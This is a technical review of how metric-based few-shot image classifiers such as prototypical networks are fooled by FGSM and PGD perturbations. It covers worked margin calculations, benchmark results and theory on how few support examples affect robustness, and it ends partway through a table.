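# Adversarial robustness of metric-based few-shot classifiers

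## How a classifier recognises a class from a few examples, and how it is attacked

A few-shot classifier is an image-recognition system that can learn a new class from a handful of labelled images. An ordinary neural network needs many examples of every class during training. A few-shot classifier does most of its learning on classes with plenty of labelled images, then has to tell new classes apart using perhaps one or five examples of each. Metric-based classifiers do this by measuring distance. A trained network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and the classifier assigns a new image to the class whose examples have the nearest vectors. New classes can be added without retraining.

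Like other neural networks, these classifiers can be fooled by small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defensive Few-shot Learning*, argue that few-shot models are more vulnerable than ordinary ones because they have so few labelled images per class. That is plausible, since the classifier has to estimate the location and spread of a class from those few images. But their evidence is an earlier proof, for ordinary training, that robust classifiers need more data. The weakness could also come from the encoder, which was trained on tens of thousands of images, and in that case a few more examples of the new class would not help much. To tell these explanations apart, we need to specify what the classifier computes and what the attacker may change.

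### The few-shot task

The standard test is the N-way K-shot task. The classifier is given K labelled images of each of N classes, which together form the support set, and must assign each new, unlabelled image, called a query, to one of those classes. The support set has five images in a five-way one-shot task and twenty-five in a five-way five-shot task. Random guessing scores 1/N, as Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) note in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, so chance accuracy is 20% in any five-way task.

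Five images are too few to train a deep network, so the network has to learn from a larger labelled dataset. The classes in this dataset (the base classes) do not overlap with the novel classes used at test time. Some papers call the base classes the "auxiliary set" or the "meta-training" classes.

Vinyals and colleagues also introduced episodic training, the usual way to train the encoder on the base classes, based on the principle that training conditions should match test conditions. The network trains on thousands of small simulated tasks, called episodes. As Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, each episode uses N randomly chosen base classes, with K images of each as a support set and different images of the same classes as queries. The model predicts the queries' classes from the support set, and the training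 algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those queries. Because the classes change between episodes, the encoder cannot rely on memorising any one set of them.

### Prototypical networks

The simplest metric-based design is the prototypical network, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) introduced in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. It handles a task in four steps.

1. The encoder f turns each support image into a feature vector. In their experiments with 84 × 84 colour photographs, the vector had 1,600 entries.
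2. The classifier averages the K vectors of each class n. The average is the class's prototype: cₙ = (1/K) · Σ f(xᵢ), where the sum runs over the support images of class n. With one example, the prototype is simply that example's feature vector.
3. The same encoder processes the query x, and the classifier measures the squared Euclidean distance from f(x) to every prototype: dₙ = ‖f(x) − cₙ‖².
4. A softmax over the negative distances turns them into probabilities: p(n) = exp(−dₙ) / Σₘ exp(−dₘ). The nearest prototype gets the highest probability.

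The training loss is −log p for the true class, averaged over the episode's queries. All the trainable weights are in the encoder. They stay fixed at test time, and the support set affects the prediction only through the prototypes.

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers per image, and the task is two-way two-shot. The support images of class A are at (0, 1) and (2, 1), and those of class B are at (3, 0) and (3, 2). The prototypes are then (1, 1) for A and (3, 1) for B. A query that belongs to A is at (1.5, 2). Its squared distance is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25 to A's prototype and 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 to B's. The softmax gives A a probability of about 0.88. The query's margin is the difference between the two squared distances, 3.25 − 1.25 = 2, and the classification is correct as long as the margin stays above zero.

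When the squares are expanded, the term ‖f(x)‖² appears in the distance to every class and cancels, so the margin is a linear function of the query's features. In this example it is 8 − 4z₁, where z₁ is the first feature. The boundary between the classes is the line z₁ = 2, halfway between the prototypes, and the second feature has no influence. Snell and colleagues show that any prototypical network with squared Euclidean distance is a linear classifier on top of the encoder, with weights 2cₙ and bias −‖cₙ‖² for class n, so any curvature in the decision boundary comes from the encoder.

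Shifting the query's features by 0.6, from (1.5, 2) to (2.1, 2), lowers the margin to −0.4 and the probability of A to 0.40, so the classifier predicts B. An attacker can change only the pixels, not the features directly, so the damage depends on how far a small pixel change moves the encoder's features. It also depends on where the boundary lies, which varies with the task's support images.

### Other ways of comparing images

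Other metric-based classifiers keep the encoder but change how images are compared. The matching networks of Vinyals and colleagues compare the query with each support image instead of with a class average. Each support image adds to the score for its own label, with a weight that grows with its similarity to the query. With one example per class and the same distance measure, a matching network is the same model as a prototypical network.

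*Learning to Compare* (Sung, Yang and colleagues, 2017) replaces the fixed distance with a learned one. Its relation network joins the features of the query to those of a class and passes both through a second small network, which outputs a score between 0 and 1.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) propose DN4 in *Revisiting Local Descriptor based Image-to-Class Measure for Few-shot Learning*. DN4 represents an 84 × 84 image as 441 local vectors, one for each patch. It finds each vector's nearest neighbours among all the patches of a class and adds up the similarities, so even a single support image supplies 441 points for comparison.

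Mahalanobis-distance classifiers use a class's spread (its covariance) as well as its mean. *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification* (Bateni, Goyal and colleagues, 2019) estimates the covariance from the support set and uses it to scale each distance, so a deviation counts for less in directions where the class varies a lot.

### The benchmarks

Most experiments use one of three image collections. miniImageNet, also from Vinyals and colleagues, has 60,000 colour photographs of 84 × 84 pixels, 600 in each of 100 classes. The usual split is 64 base classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 novel classes for testing. Ren and colleagues objected that this split can put similar classes in both training and testing. For example, "pipe organ" is a base class and "electric guitar" a novel one. Their tieredImageNet groups 608 classes into 34 broad categories, each used entirely for training,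 validation or testing, so all musical instruments are in the same set. *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues, 2018) introduced CIFAR-FS, which is built like miniImageNet but from the 32 × 32 images of the CIFAR-100 collection.

On five-way miniImageNet tasks, Snell and colleagues report 49.42% accuracy with one example per class and 68.20% with five. Vinyals and colleagues got 23.0% and 26.6% by matching raw pixels, which is hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing, so nearly all of the accuracy above chance comes from the encoder.

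These numbers depend a good deal on the training setup. The 49.42% came from an encoder trained on 30-way episodes. Sung and colleagues point out that the same method reaches only 46.14% with five-way training episodes, and Bertinetto and colleagues got 42.9% with a larger encoder. A gap of a few points between two papers therefore means little, and comparisons within one paper are much safer.

### Perturbing an image

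*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an adversarial example as an input altered slightly, in a worst-case direction, so that the model gets it wrong. The alteration is called the adversarial perturbation. Experimenters limit its size with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. A common choice is ε = 8/255, or about 0.03, which allows a pixel at 120 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale to take any value between 112 and 128. The budget does not limit how many pixels change.

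Goodfellow and colleagues also gave the simplest recipe for finding a perturbation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image and L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns the true class a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, moving every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Against a prototypical network, L is −log p for the query's true class, and the gradient is backpropagated through the distances and the encoder to the pixels.

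FGSM takes one backward pass through the network, but with ε = 0.25 it raised one network's error rate on handwritten digits from about 1% to 89.4%.

FGSM buys its speed at a price. It measures the gradient once, at the original image, and then takes the largest step the budget allows, although the gradient may have changed along the way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was meant to be fast and does not look for the smallest perturbation that works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same move in small steps:

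xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step, and Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Few-shot experiments often use 20 steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. Four steps in one direction are enough to change a pixel by ε, which leaves 16 steps to adjust the perturbation.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how close PGD comes to the worst possible perturbation by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several digits and small photographs. For each image, the runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, but conceded that PGD could miss an isolated, far worse perturbation.

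### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of queries the classifier gets right without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under one. Robust accuracy is always specific to an attack and a value of ε. A stronger attack might find errors that a weaker one missed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against the worst perturbations within the budget.

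Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, ran the 20-step PGD attack on an undefended prototypical network. Its accuracy fell from 70.23% to 0.00% on five-shot miniImageNet tasks, and from 79.66% to 0.00% on CIFAR-FS. Accuracy can fall below the 20% expected from random guessing because the attacker chooses each perturbation to make the network misclassify that particular image.

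One-shot accuracy also falls to 0.00% under the attack, from 43.26% and 59.56%. Because one-shot and five-shot classifiers both drop to zero, the attack is too strong to show whether having fewer examples makes a classifier less robust. A comparison needs a smaller perturbation budget, a weaker attack or a more robust encoder.

Even where the scores stay above zero, one-shot tasks start from a lower clean accuracy, so comparing robust accuracies directly would mix this difference with the effect of the attack. The retained fraction, robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, partly corrects for this. A classifier that goes from 60% to 30% retains half. However, the fraction does not account for chance. A five-way classifier that goes from 30% to 20% retains two thirds of its accuracy, even though random guessing would also score 20%.

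### What the attacker can reach

A few-shot classifier takes in two kinds of image at test time, and an attacker might tamper with either. In face recognition on a phone, for example, the support set is the photographs the owner stored during setup, and a query is the image the camera captures at each unlocking. Most robustness research assumes an attack on the query. Li and colleagues, in their work on defensive few-shot learning, state that the adversary can manipulate the queries but has no access to the support set. Such an attack changes the query's features and leaves the prototypes unchanged. In support poisoning, the attacker instead perturbs the stored examples, which shifts the prototypes and can affect every later query.

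Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model and can compute the gradient exactly. For a few-shot classifier, this means knowing the support set as well as the encoder's weights, because the loss depends on prototypes computed from the support set. In a transfer attack, the attacker has neither, so they build a perturbation against a stand-in model and hope it also fools the target. It often does. Goodfellow and colleagues describe how models with different architectures, trained on different data, tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples.

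Goldblum and colleagues attacked R2-D2, a few-shot classifier by Bertinetto and colleagues that fits a small linear model to the support features instead of averaging them as a prototypical network does. They computed the perturbations on a different network, which they had trained to withstand attacks. On five-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, the undefended R2-D2 correctly classified 82.81% of clean queries and 0.00% of perturbed ones. This result covers only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that keeping the weights secret gives an undefended few-shot classifier little protection.

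## How a gradient-sign step moves a query to the wrong class

Even if the class means were exact, as they nearly would be with thousands of support images per class, an attacker could make the classifier fail by perturbing the query. The remaining weakness would come from the encoder alone, and a short calculation gives the approximate size of the perturbation needed.

### From pixels to the margin

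Write μa for the mean feature vector of the query's true class, μb for that of a rival class, and z for the query's own features. The margin, as before, is the difference between the two squared distances:

m = ‖z − μb‖² − ‖z − μa‖² = 2z·(μa − μb) + ‖μb‖² − ‖μa‖²

The last two terms are the same for every query, so the attacker can affect only the first, which decreases as z moves in the direction from μa to μb.

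The pixels act on z through the encoder. If the attacker adds a small change δ to the pixels, the features change by about Jδ. Here J is the encoder's Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which one feature changes as one pixel value rises. Putting Jδ into the margin gives

change in m ≈ 2(μa − μb)·Jδ = Σ gᵢδᵢ, with g = 2Jᵀ(μa − μb)

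So each pixel value i has a single number gᵢ, the rate at which it changes the margin. The attacker may move each pixel by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. The best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε, downwards where gᵢ is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each pixel then lowers the margin by ε|gᵢ|, and together they lower it by

ε Σ|gᵢ| = 2ε‖Jᵀ(μa − μb)‖₁

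where ‖·‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. The query crosses the boundary when ε exceeds m / Σ|gᵢ|. This is a first-order estimate: it treats the encoder as linear over the range of the perturbation, and it ignores the pixels that are already fully black or white and cannot move further.

With two classes, this step is exactly FGSM. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which rises as the margin m falls, so the same pixel changes raise the loss and lower the margin. With five classes, the loss gradient combines the gradients of four margins, one per rival class, each weighted by the probability the classifier gives that rival. FGSM therefore pushes the query mainly towards the most probable rival, though some pixels may change in a direction that favours another.

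The rates gᵢ depend on the task as well as on the image, because μa − μb depends on which classes are in the support set. For example, the same photograph of a dog needs a different perturbation when the other class is wolves than when it is sofas.

### A worked example

In an example with a two-feature encoder, the class means are μa = (1, 0) and μb = (0, 1), and a query of class a is at z = (0.7, 0.3). Its squared distance is 0.18 to μa and 0.98 to μb, so the margin is 0.80.

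Suppose the image has 1,000 pixels, and each changes the margin at a rate of 0.05, for example by raising one feature at a rate of 0.0125 and lowering the other at the same rate. Changing a single pixel from black to white moves the margin by only 0.05, a sixteenth of what the attacker needs. Changing all 1,000 pixels by ε in the right directions lowers the margin by 1,000 × 0.05 × ε = 50ε, which reaches 0.80 at ε = 0.016, or about four grey levels out of 255. This moves the features from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the two means.

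The gradient-sign step works mainly because it chooses the direction of each pixel's change to reduce the margin. If the attacker moved every pixel by the same 0.016 but chose the directions at random, the effects would mostly cancel, and the margin would typically change by about 0.025. This is why a classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail under a gradient-sign perturbation of the same size. A real miniImageNet photograph has 21,168 pixel values, so the rate at which the margin changes with each value can be much smaller than 0.05 and the combined effect can still be large.

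A query's robustness depends on its margin relative to the encoder's sensitivity, so a large margin in feature space does not protect it by itself. If the encoder doubled every feature, the margin would grow from 0.80 to 3.20, but every gᵢ would also grow fourfold, and the query would still cross at ε = 0.016. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that an unconstrained network can turn an arbitrarily small change in the input into an arbitrarily large change in the features. Noise in the prototypes can shift the margin, but the query in this example crosses without it.

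### Undefended classifiers under PGD

In early experiments, undefended few-shot classifiers failed almost completely at ε = 8/255, about twice the budget in the example. In a typical result, Goldblum and colleagues reduced a prototypical network's accuracy to 0.00% with either one or five examples per class.

R2-D2 and MetaOptNet, two classifiers that do not measure distances to prototypes, did no better in the same miniImageNet tests. R2-D2's clean accuracy was 73.02% with five examples and 55.22% with one, while MetaOptNet's was 78.12% and 60.65%. Under attack, all four fell to 0.00%. MetaOptNet fits a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between classes. Goldblum and colleagues considered its failure significant because a wide gap is supposed to make a classifier robust. They concluded that a robust method for learning from the support set is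 not enough when the encoder has had only ordinary training.

*Robust Few-Shot Ensemble Learning with Focal Diversity-Based Pruning* (2024) gives results for six methods under the same budget and number of steps. Each method's encoder was a separately trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network.

| Method | How it classifies a query | One-shot clean | One-shot under PGD | Five-shot clean | Five-shot under PGD |
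|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching network | Similarity to each support image | 50.89% | 0.20% | 64.13% | 0.24% |
| Prototypical network | Distance to class means | 51.72% | 0.60% | 68.28% | 0.09% |
| Relation network | Learned comparison score | 47.07% | 0.65% | 61.87% | 0.20% |
| SimpleShot | Nearest neighbour, without episodic training | 62.61% | 0.00% | 77.56% | 0.00% |
| DeepEMD | Cost of matching parts of two images | 64.20% | 0.00% | 80.51% | 0.00% |
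| MAML | Retrains the network on the support set | 47.57% | 0.12% | 60.55% | 0.06% |

The choice of comparison made almost no difference at this budget, but the images can matter more. MAML also scored 0.03% in Goldblum and colleagues' five-shot miniImageNet test, but it scored 82.28% on Omniglot, an easier dataset of handwritten characters.

In the same experiments, perturbations computed on DeepEMD and transferred to the prototypical network left it with 28.16% accuracy in one-shot tasks and 40.80% in five-shot tasks, a little over half its clean accuracy in both cases. By contrast, the earlier attack built on another network reduced R2-D2 to 0.00%. Keeping the model hidden from the attacker can therefore preserve some accuracy, but how much depends on which substitute network the attacker uses.

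None of these comparisons changes the classifier while holding the encoder fixed. Khan and colleagues did this outside the few-shot setting, comparing a linear classifier, a support vector machine and a classifier with one learned prototype per class on the same trained, frozen encoder. The prototypes came from tens of thousands of training images, so scarce data was not a problem. On handwritten digits, PGD had reduced the accuracy of all three to nearly zero by ε = 0.20.

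Using prototypes in the classifier on top helped somewhat, though it did not prevent the collapse. In a separate attack that searched for the smallest successful perturbation, the average size needed was 1.57 for the prototype classifier and 0.91 for the other two, measured as Euclidean distance across all pixels.

### Budgets below one grey level

A budget of 8/255 is too large to show how these methods differ. Li and colleagues used FGSM with much smaller budgets to attack DN4, the classifier that compares local patches. The prototype formula does not apply exactly to DN4, but the attacker still moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. All the results below are for five-way five-shot tasks with a four-layer encoder and no defence.

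| Images | Encoder training | Clean | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.007 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | Episodic | 70.39% | 16.18% | 9.81% | 8.65% |
| miniImageNet | Ordinary classification | 57.74% | 33.99% | 24.07% | 21.54% |
| tieredImageNet | Episodic | 74.11% | 23.99% | 12.58% | 10.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | Episodic | 59.93% | 9.18% | 6.87% | 6.70% |
| Stanford Dogs | Episodic | 75.95% | 15.41% | 6.89% | 5.69% |

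The smallest budget, 0.003, is about three quarters of one grey level. At this budget, the attack reduced the episodically trained model's accuracy on miniImageNet from 70.39% to 16.18%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

The first two rows are the most useful for separating the effect of the encoder from that of the support set. Both models had the same architecture, base classes, DN4 comparison and five examples per class, but Li and colleagues trained their encoders differently. At ε = 0.003, the episodic model retained 23% of its clean accuracy and the other model 59%, a gap that the number of examples cannot explain.

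Ordinary training isn't enough to make an encoder robust, since SimpleShot's encoder was also trained that way and SimpleShot scored 0.00% under PGD at the larger budget. Li and colleagues warn that training the same method repeatedly can give quite different results, and they fixed the random seeds instead of averaging over several runs. This comparison also used only FGSM, so some of the gap could come from the attack working less well on one of the encoders.

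### Why surviving FGSM proves little

Accuracy under FGSM is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which can be far lower. One reason is curvature, which can change the gradient during FGSM's single large step. In the 1,000-pixel example, imagine that 600 of the pixels reverse their effect once they have moved by 0.01. FGSM still moves every pixel by the full budget of 0.03. The 600 pixels first lower the margin by 0.3 and then raise it by 0.6, while the other 400 lower it by 0.6. The margin ends at 0.50, so the classifier is still correct.

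PGD takes smaller steps, so it would keep the changes to the 600 pixels close to 0.01, where they reduce the margin most, and keep moving the other 400. The margin would fall to about −0.10, and the classifier would misclassify the query. In this example, FGSM is less effective with a budget of 0.03 than with 0.01, where the margin would be 0.30.

Khan and colleagues measured a gap of this kind. They trained an encoder to limit how far small input changes move its features, and put a prototype classifier on top. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.20, the model's accuracy was about 81% under FGSM and about 53% under 40-step PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by about 28 points.

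PGD can also fail if the gradient carries no useful information, a problem called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. Suppose the encoder in the worked example multiplied every feature by 20. The predictions would stay the same, and the query would still cross the boundary at ε = 0.016. But the margin would be 320, and the rival's probability would be about 10⁻¹³⁹, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the loss would then be zero for every pixel. FGSM and PGD started from the original image would both return it unchanged, so the classifier would look perfectly robust. An attacker could easily avoid this by lowering the margin directly instead of raising the loss.

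This has misled researchers before. Khan and colleagues recount that proponents of defensive distillation, a training method, reported cutting the success rate of attacks to 0.5%. The stronger attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* then succeeded 100% of the time, with or without the defence.

If a model does worse under FGSM than under PGD, its gradient near the original image is probably misleading. With a sound gradient, PGD's small steps should do at least as much damage as FGSM's one large step. When they do less, the large step has probably escaped the region where the gradient misleads. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) describes this pattern in several defences for large image models in which training adjusts only about 1% of the parameters. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, removed nearly all of their apparent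 robustness.

The loss used in the attack also has to match the decision the model makes. In preliminary experiments, Khan and colleagues mistakenly used their whole training loss, including the term that discouraged large movements in feature space. Including that term weakened the attack and made the model appear much more robust than it was.

An evaluation therefore needs several kinds of attack. Random restarts run PGD from different points within the budget, in case one run gets stuck. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used checklist, which calls for adapting the attack to the defence, using varied attacks, and checking that each has converged. AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, automates part of this. Two of the four are versions of PGD, and another, Square Attack, needs no gradients. Khan and colleagues report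 that when AutoAttack's creators, Croce and Hein, re-tested 49 published defences, robust accuracy was lower than originally claimed in all but one case. It fell by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight.

Some few-shot researchers still rely on FGSM. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025), a few-shot classifier trained to resist perturbations, reports 78.0% accuracy at ε = 0.10. But its FGSM formula applies the gradient-sign step to feature maps inside the network. An attacker who controls only the image cannot set those values freely, and an ε for features is not comparable to an ε for pixels. The reported accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would do against PGD on its input.

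Masking is not a concern for the undefended classifiers above, because PGD already reduces their accuracy to zero or close to it. It matters more for scores that stay well above zero, including the FGSM results that compare one-shot with five-shot tasks.

### Modern encoders

The encoders in those experiments were small by current standards and learned only from the base classes of one benchmark. Much larger encoders trained on far more images are also fragile without a defence, although the recent tests closest to this question used related tasks rather than the usual five-way benchmarks.

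One such encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to place images and matching text close together in feature space. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing its features with those of written class names, so it needs no support images. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that 10-step PGD at ε = 4/255, half the usual budget, reduced accuracy from 65.43% to 0.00% on a flower dataset and from 52.07% to 0.00% on a car dataset. The class vectors come from text, so errors in averaging a handful of images cannot be the cause.

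DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on unlabelled images, shows a similar weakness. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), the smallest version tested performed well on images that were blurred, JPEG-compressed or stripped of colour, but a plain PGD attack made it perform much worse on every measure.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) describes the test closest to few-shot classification. The detector checks manufactured objects for defects. It stores DINOv2 features for patches of one to eight normal images, and scores a new image by how far its patch features are from their nearest stored neighbours.

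With this detector, a small change to the image can switch which stored patch is nearest, which changes the gradient abruptly. Khan and Krawczyk found the gradients too noisy for ordinary gradient attacks, so they trained a small network to predict the nearest-neighbour distances and computed the gradient through that instead. DN4 also relies on nearest neighbours among patches. If its gradients are similarly noisy, the FGSM results above may understate its vulnerability.

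Khan and Krawczyk measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen defective image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 50%. With one stored normal image, 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255 lowered AUROC from 96.5% to 20.8% on MVTec-AD, a standard set of industrial photographs. With eight images, it fell from 98.0% to 23.5%. On two other datasets, storing eight images instead of one raised AUROC under attack by 3.2 and 4.0 points, but it remained below 35%.

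## Error in a class mean estimated from few examples

An attacker can fool a classifier even when its class means are exact. A few-shot classifier also has error in its means, because it estimates each one from only one or five images. This error may make the classifier easier to attack by misplacing the decision boundary and leaving some queries with small margins. The error certainly lowers clean accuracy, but whether it also reduces robustness is harder to establish. The usual evidence is a theorem about a much simpler learning problem.

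### How far off a prototype is

Suppose a class's feature vectors have mean μ and covariance Σ. The trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the individual features, which is also the expected squared distance from one image's features to μ. A prototype c that averages K independently chosen images has an expected squared error of

E‖c − μ‖² = tr(Σ)/K

With one example, the prototype is typically as far from the class mean as any other image of the class. Averaging five examples instead of one cuts the expected squared error by 80% and the typical distance by about 55%.

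The errors also tend to push prototypes apart, so the classes look better separated than they are. Bendou, Gripon and colleagues prove in *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* that the squared distance between two estimated means exceeds the true one by tr(Σa + Σb)/K on average. Their predictions of a few-shot classifier's accuracy from its support set were poor until they corrected for this bias.

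The effect on a query's margin is less one-sided. If ea and eb are the errors in the two prototypes, a query of class a with features z and true margin m has an estimated margin of

m + 2(z − μa)·ea − 2(z − μb)·eb + ‖eb‖² − ‖ea‖²

The two terms with dot products average to zero over different support sets. The last two cancel on average if the classes are equally spread out, so the typical margin does not shrink. (If class a is more spread out than class b, class a's queries lose some margin on average.) However, the margins vary more, and some queries end up close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

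In the earlier two-feature example, the true means were (1, 0) and (0, 1). The query at (0.7, 0.3) had a margin of 0.80 and crossed the boundary at ε = 0.016, about four grey levels. If single support images put the prototypes at (1.1, −0.1) and (0.3, 0.9) instead, the margin falls to 0.20 and the query crosses at about ε = 0.004, or one grey level. If both errors had pointed the opposite way, the margin would have been 1.56 and the attacker would have needed about seven grey levels.

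The queries that lose the most margin are misclassified even without an attack, so clean accuracy falls as well. If having few examples makes a classifier fragile, and not just inaccurate, robust accuracy must fall by a larger proportion than clean accuracy.

### What the error costs without an attack

Three papers bound or measure how having few examples affects the classification of clean queries. None tests an attack, so they can support only the first half of the hypothesis, that the error misplaces the boundary.

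Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, analyse prototypical networks under the assumption that every class has Gaussian features with the same covariance. They prove that the average margin equals the squared distance between the true means, regardless of K, the number of examples per class. K affects only how much the margin varies, through a factor of 1 + 1/K on the within-class covariance. The 1 comes from the query's deviation from its class mean, and the 1/K from the prototype's. The factor falls from 2 with one example to 1.2 with five and approaches 1 as K grows, so five examples already give most of the possible reduction.

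Cao and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on accuracy, and their experiments agree with its general shape. They trained four-layer encoders on episodes with one, five or ten examples per class, then tested each encoder with all three numbers. These are the results for five-way miniImageNet tasks:

| Examples per class in training episodes | Tested with 1 | Tested with 5 | Tested with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
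| 1 | 48.89% | 64.70% | 68.90% |
| 5 | 44.75% | 67.23% | 72.36% |
| 10 | 39.99% | 66.23% | 72.47% |

Each row uses one kind of encoder, so the differences within a row come from the support set. In the first row, going from one example to five adds almost 16 points, and going from five to ten adds about four.

The columns show that the encoder also changes with the number of training examples per class. In one-shot tests, the encoder trained on ten-shot episodes scored nine points lower than the one trained on one-shot episodes. Cao and colleagues suggest that training with few examples makes the encoder reduce the spread within each class, because that spread does more harm when the prototypes are noisy. Their measurements support this, since the ratio of between-class to within-class variance fell as the number of training examples per class rose.

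Researchers usually train an encoder with the same number of examples per class as they test with. A typical comparison of one-shot and five-shot robustness therefore also compares two different encoders, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of averaging more examples at test time.

*A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification* (Hou and Sato, 2021) drops the assumptions of Gaussian features and equal covariances. Its upper bound on the error contains a new term, 4/K times the average within-class variance of ‖f(x)‖², the squared length of the feature vector. A support image whose feature vector points in the right direction can still make a poor prototype if the vector is unusually long. Averaging several images reduces the effect of unusual lengths.

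The bound is too loose to predict accuracy. For two classes it never falls below 50% error, because two terms in its denominator are each at least as large as the numerator. But it does suggest rescaling every feature vector to length 1, and it implies that this should help most when K is small. Hou and Sato tested this on encoders trained by ordinary classification. On miniImageNet, rescaling raised one-shot accuracy from 46.36% to 59.60% and five-shot accuracy from 73.97% to 77.12%. On CIFAR-FS, it raised one-shot accuracy by about 18 points and five-shot accuracy by about four.

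A large part of the one-shot penalty in these encoders therefore came from the lengths of the vectors, and rescaling them, a simple change to the classifier, removed that part without any new images. Rescaling may or may not also help against an attacker, because it changes both the margin and how strongly each pixel affects the features.

In *One-Shot Image Classification by Learning to Restore Prototypes*, Xue and Wang (2020) trained a small network, RestoreNet, to reduce this error directly. Its training inputs were base-class images far from their class mean, and the target output was the mean of all the class's images. At test time, they averaged each one-shot prototype with RestoreNet's output for it. On miniImageNet, this reduced the average distance from a prototype to its class centre from 1.80 to 1.08, about as much as averaging three images would.

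But accuracy rose only from 57.63% to 59.28%. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that two or three extra real images would normally raise it much more. RestoreNet probably gained so little because it moves many prototypes in a similar way. If every prototype moves halfway towards one shared point, the prototypes can all get closer to their class centres while the boundary between any two of them keeps its direction. In one of Xue and Wang's tests, a version of RestoreNet with a single hidden unit, which can output only points along one line, still raised accuracy by 1.31 percentage points. So a prototype's distance from its class centre is a poor guide to how well the boundary is placed, even for clean queries.

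### A theorem about robustness and data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) give the strongest theoretical support for the hypothesis. They study a two-class problem with d-dimensional inputs. The class means are θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, so a typical coordinate has magnitude about 1. Each example is its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

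The learner takes n labelled examples, flips the signs of those from the second class, and averages them all to get an estimate w of θ. It then classifies an input x by the sign of w·x. This is a prototype classifier with prototypes w and −w, since the margin is 4w·x. There is no encoder, and the attacker can change each coordinate of x by up to ε.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, with high probability, if σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). A number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for 99% robust accuracy when ε is at most 1/4. They also prove that a number close to this is necessary. When σ is proportional to d^(1/4) and n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, no learning algorithm has an expected robust accuracy meaningfully above 50%.

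The proof of this last result uses the uncertainty about θ that remains after n examples. The learner's best guess for θ is a shrunken version of the average. If every coordinate of this guess is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the guess from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. No learner that has seen only those n examples can then tell the two classes apart.

### One example against five

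When d = 10,000, the class means are ±(1, …, 1), σ = 5 and ε = 0.3, each coordinate of a w estimated from one example is 1 plus noise of typical size 5, so about 42% of the coordinates have the wrong sign.

The classifier is still accurate on clean inputs because it sums over 10,000 coordinates. For a query of the positive class, the score w·x has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂. The Euclidean length ‖w‖₂ is about √(10,000 × (1 + 25)) ≈ 510, so the standard deviation is about 2,550. The mean score is therefore 3.9 standard deviations above zero, which gives a clean accuracy above 99.9%.

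To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker moves each coordinate of x by ε against the sign of the matching coordinate of w. This lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, by the same argument as for the gradient-sign step. If w were exact, its L1 norm would be 10,000 and the attack would lower the score by 3,000, which is harmless. But the noise raises the average absolute value of a coordinate from 1 to about 4.07, so the L1 norm is about 40,700 and the attack lowers the score by 12,200. The expected score drops from 10,000 to −2,200, and only about 19% of queries still have a positive score.

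Averaging more examples shrinks the noise in w and, with it, the cost of the attack:

| Examples averaged | Average size of a coordinate of w | Score lost to the attack | Standard deviation of score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
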